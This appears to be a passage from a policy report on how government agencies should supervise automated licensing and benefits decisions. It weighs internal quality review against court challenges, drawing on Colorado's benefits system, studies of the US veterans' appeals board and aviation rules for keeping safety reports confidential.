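| Purpose | Reduce errors across all decisions | Protect a person or firm from an unlawful decision |
| What it examines | The system, over many cases | Usually one decision and its record |
| Standard | Error rate | Lawfulness |
| What starts it | A schedule, an alarm, an update or a staff report | Somebody who lost and is willing to contest it |
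| Timing | Before launch and continuously afterwards | Months or years after the decision |
| Who sees the evidence | Agency staff, and sometimes the vendor | Both sides, and often the public |
| Remedy | Suspend, restrict or repair the system | Cancel the decision or send it back |

The difference in standards matters most, because a decision can meet one and fail the other. Suppose the licensing system gets only 0.5% of cases wrong, and it refuses a builder whose insurance has expired. A quality reviewer would count this refusal as correct. But the statute requires an official to decide, no official saw the application, and the refusal letter gives no reasons, so a court could set the decision aside.

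Now suppose the system gets 40% of demolition licences wrong, so it gets 600 of the 1,000 right. One of the 600 is a refusal to a builder with no experience of demolition. An official reads the original file, agrees with the refusal, and explains it properly. The builder would probably lose a court challenge, and should. But the system owner should immediately stop the system from handling demolition licences, and would be seriously mistaken to treat the court victory as evidence that the system works.

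People may also reject a system's decisions even when it is accurate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people ask whether an authority follows rules they recognise, gives reasons they can understand and lets them challenge the result. Although this claim is about people's beliefs rather than legal requirements, it suggests that an agency cannot answer a complaint about unfair treatment by publishing a low error rate.

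### Haim's case for internal rules

The legal scholar Amit Haim is the strongest advocate of internal supervision. In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) argues that courts and legislatures lack the capacity to govern agencies' algorithms, and that agencies' own rules do more to govern them. These rules include manuals, review procedures and instructions on testing, and Haim calls them the internal law of administrative algorithms.

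Courts are badly placed to oversee agencies' algorithms. People can sue only if they know that an agency used an algorithm and have lost something because of it, so judges see wrong refusals but hardly any wrong approvals. US courts also mostly decline to review an agency's enforcement priorities, which excludes many systems used to choose whom to inspect. When a court does decide a case, one wrong decision by a system may reveal little about whether the system is biased overall.

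The remedies may not help either, because courts tend to order more procedure, which takes up staff time and can leave behaviour unchanged. In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing but required warnings about its limits. Haim cites a later experiment in which such warnings did not change how people used a machine's advice.

Legislatures have to define AI and fix safeguards in advance, while the systems keep changing. If they require human review, an agency can comply in name only, or its reviewers can add their own errors to the machine's. Agency staff, by contrast, can examine the data, ask front-line officials what goes wrong, change the design and test it again. The federal guidance that Haim reviews mostly recommends this sort of work, such as continuous evaluation, clearly assigned responsibilities and separate teams for building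 and assessing a system.

Haim also thinks courts should not enforce internal guidance against the agency that wrote it. If every guideline could lead to a lawsuit, agencies would write fewer. Applicants would also demand that officials follow an algorithm when it favoured them and ignore it when it did not. This argument is much less persuasive when the agency has promised to hear a builder before refusing a licence, because the builder may be the only person who will insist that the agency keep its promise.

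Internal rules can fail too, according to Haim, because staff resist them, people at different levels have different incentives, and an agency's goals conflict. US immigration officers, for example, pressured their agency into adjusting a risk tool to favour the detentions they wanted. Staff who screen reports of child abuse know that a missed case may make the front page, while a needless investigation will not. They may therefore override the system when it rates a child as low risk but seldom question a high score.

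Haim would therefore keep some external legal controls. Agencies should have to publish which systems they use and how they assess them, and bodies such as the GAO should inspect them. Class actions could help by showing a court a pattern instead of one unusual case, but Haim thinks lawsuits over algorithms have so far done little to improve how agencies work.

### Citron's case for procedural rights

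Colorado's benefits system is a good test of Haim's view, because people inside the agency clearly knew that it was going wrong. In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron (2008) describes how programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. A newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, and the state corrected the rule in March 2007.

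Eligibility workers reviewed the system's decisions before they became final. When they saw a wrong answer, they sometimes entered false data to get the right one, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. The system still made hundreds of thousands of errors. According to Citron, the scale of the failure and the lawsuits that followed forced officials to spend heavily on finding and correcting the faulty rules. Haim is right that insiders have the best information, but in Colorado, as with the ignored warnings about Robodebt, that information was not enough to make the agency act.

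Citron proposes a set of rights and duties that she calls technological due process. A system should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency can tell people why they lost. Officials who hear appeals should receive training on automation bias and have to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Calo and Citron (2020) add in *The Automated Administrative State* that the lack of audit trails had made automated decisions difficult to challenge.

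She would also change how courts apply the *Mathews* factors, which weigh the value of an extra safeguard against its cost. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to find out why the licensing system misreads insurance certificates, and a wrongly refused builder loses $10,000 of work. If the court considers one builder, the fee is four times the loss. If the same fault affects 400 builders, their losses total $4 million, and the fee is 1% of that. Judges who consider each case alone will keep refusing investigations that would save far more than they cost.

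Citron, like Haim, wants agencies to test their systems before launch and whenever policy changes, using cases designed by independent experts. They differ mainly over who can make an unwilling agency do this.

A court can help hold an agency accountable for an AI system's decisions without fully understanding the system. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that legislatures and courts have long overseen agencies that know more than they do and may have different aims, partly by imposing procedural requirements. A judge who cannot evaluate a pesticide study can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo's short paper is about using AI systems to help govern AI, and it suggests that similar requirements could partly make up for not understanding why such a system decided as it did.

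A language model's stated reasons may have played no part in its answer. Caputo hopes that research on models' inner workings will eventually give better assurance than anyone can get about human officials. For now, courts should pay more attention to evidence the model did not write, such as the file it received, the tests the agency ran and the time an official spent on the case.

In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) propose making good management a constitutional duty. They note that tenants and debtors in US civil courts already have most of the usual procedural rights, but that millions have no lawyer and cannot use those rights effectively. Another hearing would achieve little for them. The proposal would keep adversarial hearings, but would also have judges actively look for relevant facts and courts measure and reduce their own errors. The last idea comes from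 Jerry Mashaw, who wrote about the "management side" of due process in 1974.

Marcus and colleagues write about courts, but their argument applies equally well to an agency whose applicants have no lawyers. So a builder could claim that the licensing agency had acted unlawfully by never measuring its errors. Judges would then have to decide how much measurement is enough, and Haim thinks they make that sort of judgement badly. They could mostly avoid it by asking only whether the agency measures its errors and acts on what it finds.

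### A quality review that did not improve decisions

The best evidence on whether internal review satisfies the courts comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The board hears appeals from veterans after the Department of Veterans Affairs has refused their claims, which are mostly for disability benefits. Veterans who lose there can go to a separate court. In 1998 the board set up a review programme in which experienced attorneys checked a random sample of its judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. One aim was to reduce the number of decisions the court sent back.

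Because the board chose drafts for review at random, researchers could compare them fairly with the rest. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison across more than 500,000 cases and found that the reviewed decisions fared no better in later appeals. A companion study of nearly 600,000 cases, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. David Ames, one of the researchers, had previously run the review office.

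The board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that its reviewers had found free of error, the court sent back about three-quarters of them, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

The reviewers were applying a far more lenient standard than the court. When both looked at the same decisions, the reviewers identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate. The results here cannot be explained by veterans mostly appealing the decisions that the board got wrong, because the reviewers had found nothing wrong in these decisions. That pattern of appeals can make an accurate agency lose most of its cases. For example, a board that gets 600 of 10,000 decisions wrong is 94% accurate, but if veterans appeal all 600 of those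 and 150 of the correct ones, it will lose 80% of the appeals.

The court can send a decision back even if the veteran should not have won. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that the court had returned about 80% of appealed decisions over three years, often because the board had not explained its findings adequately. Part of the gap therefore comes from decisions that reached the right result but did not meet the legal requirements. These returns are still failures for a programme that was meant to prevent them.

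Ames and colleagues conclude that the board used the programme mainly to reassure Congress and other overseers. Stricter reviewers would have lowered the accuracy figure. One of the board's judges told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the department's own general counsel questioned the figure in 2010, and about 100 staff attorneys told congressional committees in 2017 that they had lost confidence in how the board was run. In 2018 the board increased its output by 62%, to 85,288 decisions, and reported that it was 94% accurate.

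The study shows that random sampling, which the licensing agency would also use, is not enough if the reviewers are too lenient. It does not prove that quality review of an AI system would fail, because it covers a single agency and people wrote the decisions. The licensing agency can check for leniency by tracking appeals against decisions its quality team has passed. If tribunals overturn 15 of the 20 that builders appeal, the team is probably using the wrong standard. An outside auditor should also re-examine some of the sample, particularly if the agency quotes the resulting figure in public. Ames and colleagues similarly recommend combining outside legal pressure, oversight by the people affected and better internal management.

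### Who should see the error reports?

Combining internal supervision with legal challenge creates a conflict over records. Suppose a reviewer at the licensing agency notices that the system misreads certain certificates and writes a report. If lawyers for refused builders can obtain the report, managers may discourage staff from writing similar ones. If the agency can keep it secret, a builder may be unable to prove that the agency knew about the fault.

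Aviation regulators have faced this conflict for decades. Some US airlines analyse data from their own flights to spot unsafe patterns. The FAA found that these airlines would not let it take the data off their premises because they feared the public could then obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress responded in 1996 with a law, now the U.S. Code section *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*. It bars the FAA from disclosing voluntarily provided safety information if the agency finds, among other things, that disclosure would discourage people from providing such information.

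The protection does not cover the same information if the FAA obtains it another way, and a court can still order the release of protected information, according to *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, a section of the federal regulations. A related statute protects only voluntary reports, as the FAA explains in an order on safety management data. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also compromises. It may release a transcript of a cockpit voice recording but not the recording itself, according to its *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*.

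None of this has ended the dispute. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety body, complained that prosecutors and courts were not protecting voluntary reports and asked legislatures to intervene. The foundation and the airlines both have an interest in confidentiality, so their predictions about the effects of disclosure deserve some caution. The airlines' refusal to hand over their data is better evidence because it shows how they behaved.

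An agency has a weaker case for secrecy than an airline does. It can order its own staff to report errors, whereas the FAA depended on airlines to volunteer reports. A builder whose application is refused may also need the agency's error reports to contest the decision, while a passenger seldom needs an airline's safety reports for that purpose. The three main policies would work roughly as follows.

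| Policy | How freely would staff report? | What could a builder learn? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Probably less freely, and in guarded language | Nearly everything | Some faults may never reach paper |
| Protected reports with published statistics | More freely | Error rates, but not who knew what | The agency may produce flattering statistics |
| Release only to a court or auditor | Fairly freely, if release is rare | Whatever the court or auditor reveals | The builder may have to sue first |

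The best policy would probably follow aviation in treating required and voluntary information differently. The agency should publish what it has to produce anyway, including test results, error rates for each class of licence and the dates of any suspensions. It should protect reports that staff volunteer and not punish anyone for making them. An auditor should see everything and check the published figures, since GAO could not verify the veterans' board's accuracy rate for two of the four years it examined. If a case depends on what the agency knew, a judge should be able to read the protected reports and release the relevant parts.

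Protection should never cover the builder's own file, the log of the decision or the system's output. Builders need these to contest a refusal, and staff take no personal risk by creating them. A vendor's trade secrets need separate treatment. 49 USC 1114, the statute on the accident investigators' records, allows disclosure of such secrets in court under an order that keeps them confidential without impairing the case. A licensing agency could require its vendor to accept the same terms.

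### One wrong refusal, by both routes

Suppose that an update in January makes the licensing system misread insurance certificates from one trade association. If the error continues, the system will wrongly refuse 400 builders over the year, or 0.8% of the 50,000 applicants. In March it recommends refusing a roofer for lack of insurance. The reviewing official does not recognise the certificate either, so the agency issues the refusal.

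The roofer appeals in April, and a tribunal hears the case in September. She produces the certificate, and the tribunal sends the refusal back to the agency because the certificate contradicts the stated reason. The agency grants the licence in October, seven months late. Nobody at the hearing had reason to ask about other builders, although the system had wrongly refused about 300 by then. If one in 20 appealed, the tribunal would hear about 15 cases, perhaps before different members, and each would look like an isolated mistake.

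The quality team checks 125 random cases a month. The chance that its sample includes at least one of these errors is about 63% in the first month and 95% by the end of March, so the team will probably discover the fault long before the tribunal hears the roofer's appeal. But it checks only 3% of all decisions, so it will almost certainly not check the roofer's case. If the owner only repairs the system, later applicants will benefit but the roofer will still have no licence.

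The agency can help her much sooner if it uses the team's discovery to find everyone affected. In early April, staff search for refusals in which the updated system applied the insurance rule to that association's certificates. They find about 130, and 100 of them are wrong. Deciding all 130 again from the original documents, at 96 minutes each, takes 208 hours, or 1.3% of the reviewers' annual time. The roofer could have her licence by the end of April without going to the tribunal.

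### Where the two routes must meet

The search in April happened only because somebody connected a fault in the system with the people it had harmed. Agencies should make this connection routinely. When an agency loses a case, its lawyers should send the ruling to the system owner and the quality team within days. The quality team should then check whether the same cause could have affected other decisions and report the answer to the agency head.

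The same should happen when the agency settles a case or gives in before the hearing. Otherwise it could keep settling with the few builders who complain while the fault continues to harm the rest. Some losses will concern only one official's careless letter, but others will affect every case, even when the quality figures look excellent. For instance, if a tribunal holds that an official must consider each application before the agency refuses it, every refusal sent without that step has the same defect, whether or not the builder deserved a licence.

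The veterans' board has made some progress on this since the studies. GAO reports that the board's judges now receive a monthly list of their decisions that the court has sent back, and that the case system returns each one to the judge who signed it. This helps individual judges learn, but as of March 2025 the board had not given GAO a full written plan for finding the underlying causes of the errors. The board also rejected a recommendation to study whether its judges decide consistently, partly because it thought this could threaten their independence. A licensing agency could not give that reason for refusing to study an AI system's consistency, because an AI system has no judicial independence to protect.

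Courts can also make the connection themselves through class actions. The US veterans' court said in August 2018 that it would hear class actions about systemwide problems, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). But class actions are slow and need willing lawyers, so they are better as a remedy when agencies ignore their own errors than as the usual way to find those errors.

When internal supervision finds a fault, the agency should write to everyone whose decision may have depended on it, explain in plain language what went wrong, and decide their cases again without waiting for them to ask. Abiri similarly recommends that an impartial second look should be able to correct both the individual result and the rule that produced it.

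The agency needs a clear legal power to reopen final decisions, because the deadline for an appeal may have passed. That deadline should start again when the builder receives the notice. A strict limit can exclude many people, as Michigan's short deadline for claims against the state shows. The law could also provide that the notice is not in itself an admission of liability, so that the agency's lawyers have less reason to delay it. The builder should still be able to claim compensation.

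Wrong approvals need more care because the builders already have licences and may have hired staff or signed contracts. The agency cannot cancel these licences in bulk. It should ask each builder for the missing proof and offer a hearing before taking the licence away. It should suspend a licence immediately only if there is a serious danger to the public.

A duty to reopen cases means that each fault an agency finds creates more work for it. An agency short of staff might respond by checking fewer decisions or by adopting the lenient standard that the veterans' reviewers used. The legislature or an outside auditor should therefore set the minimum sample size, and the auditor should itself choose which of the passed cases to examine again.
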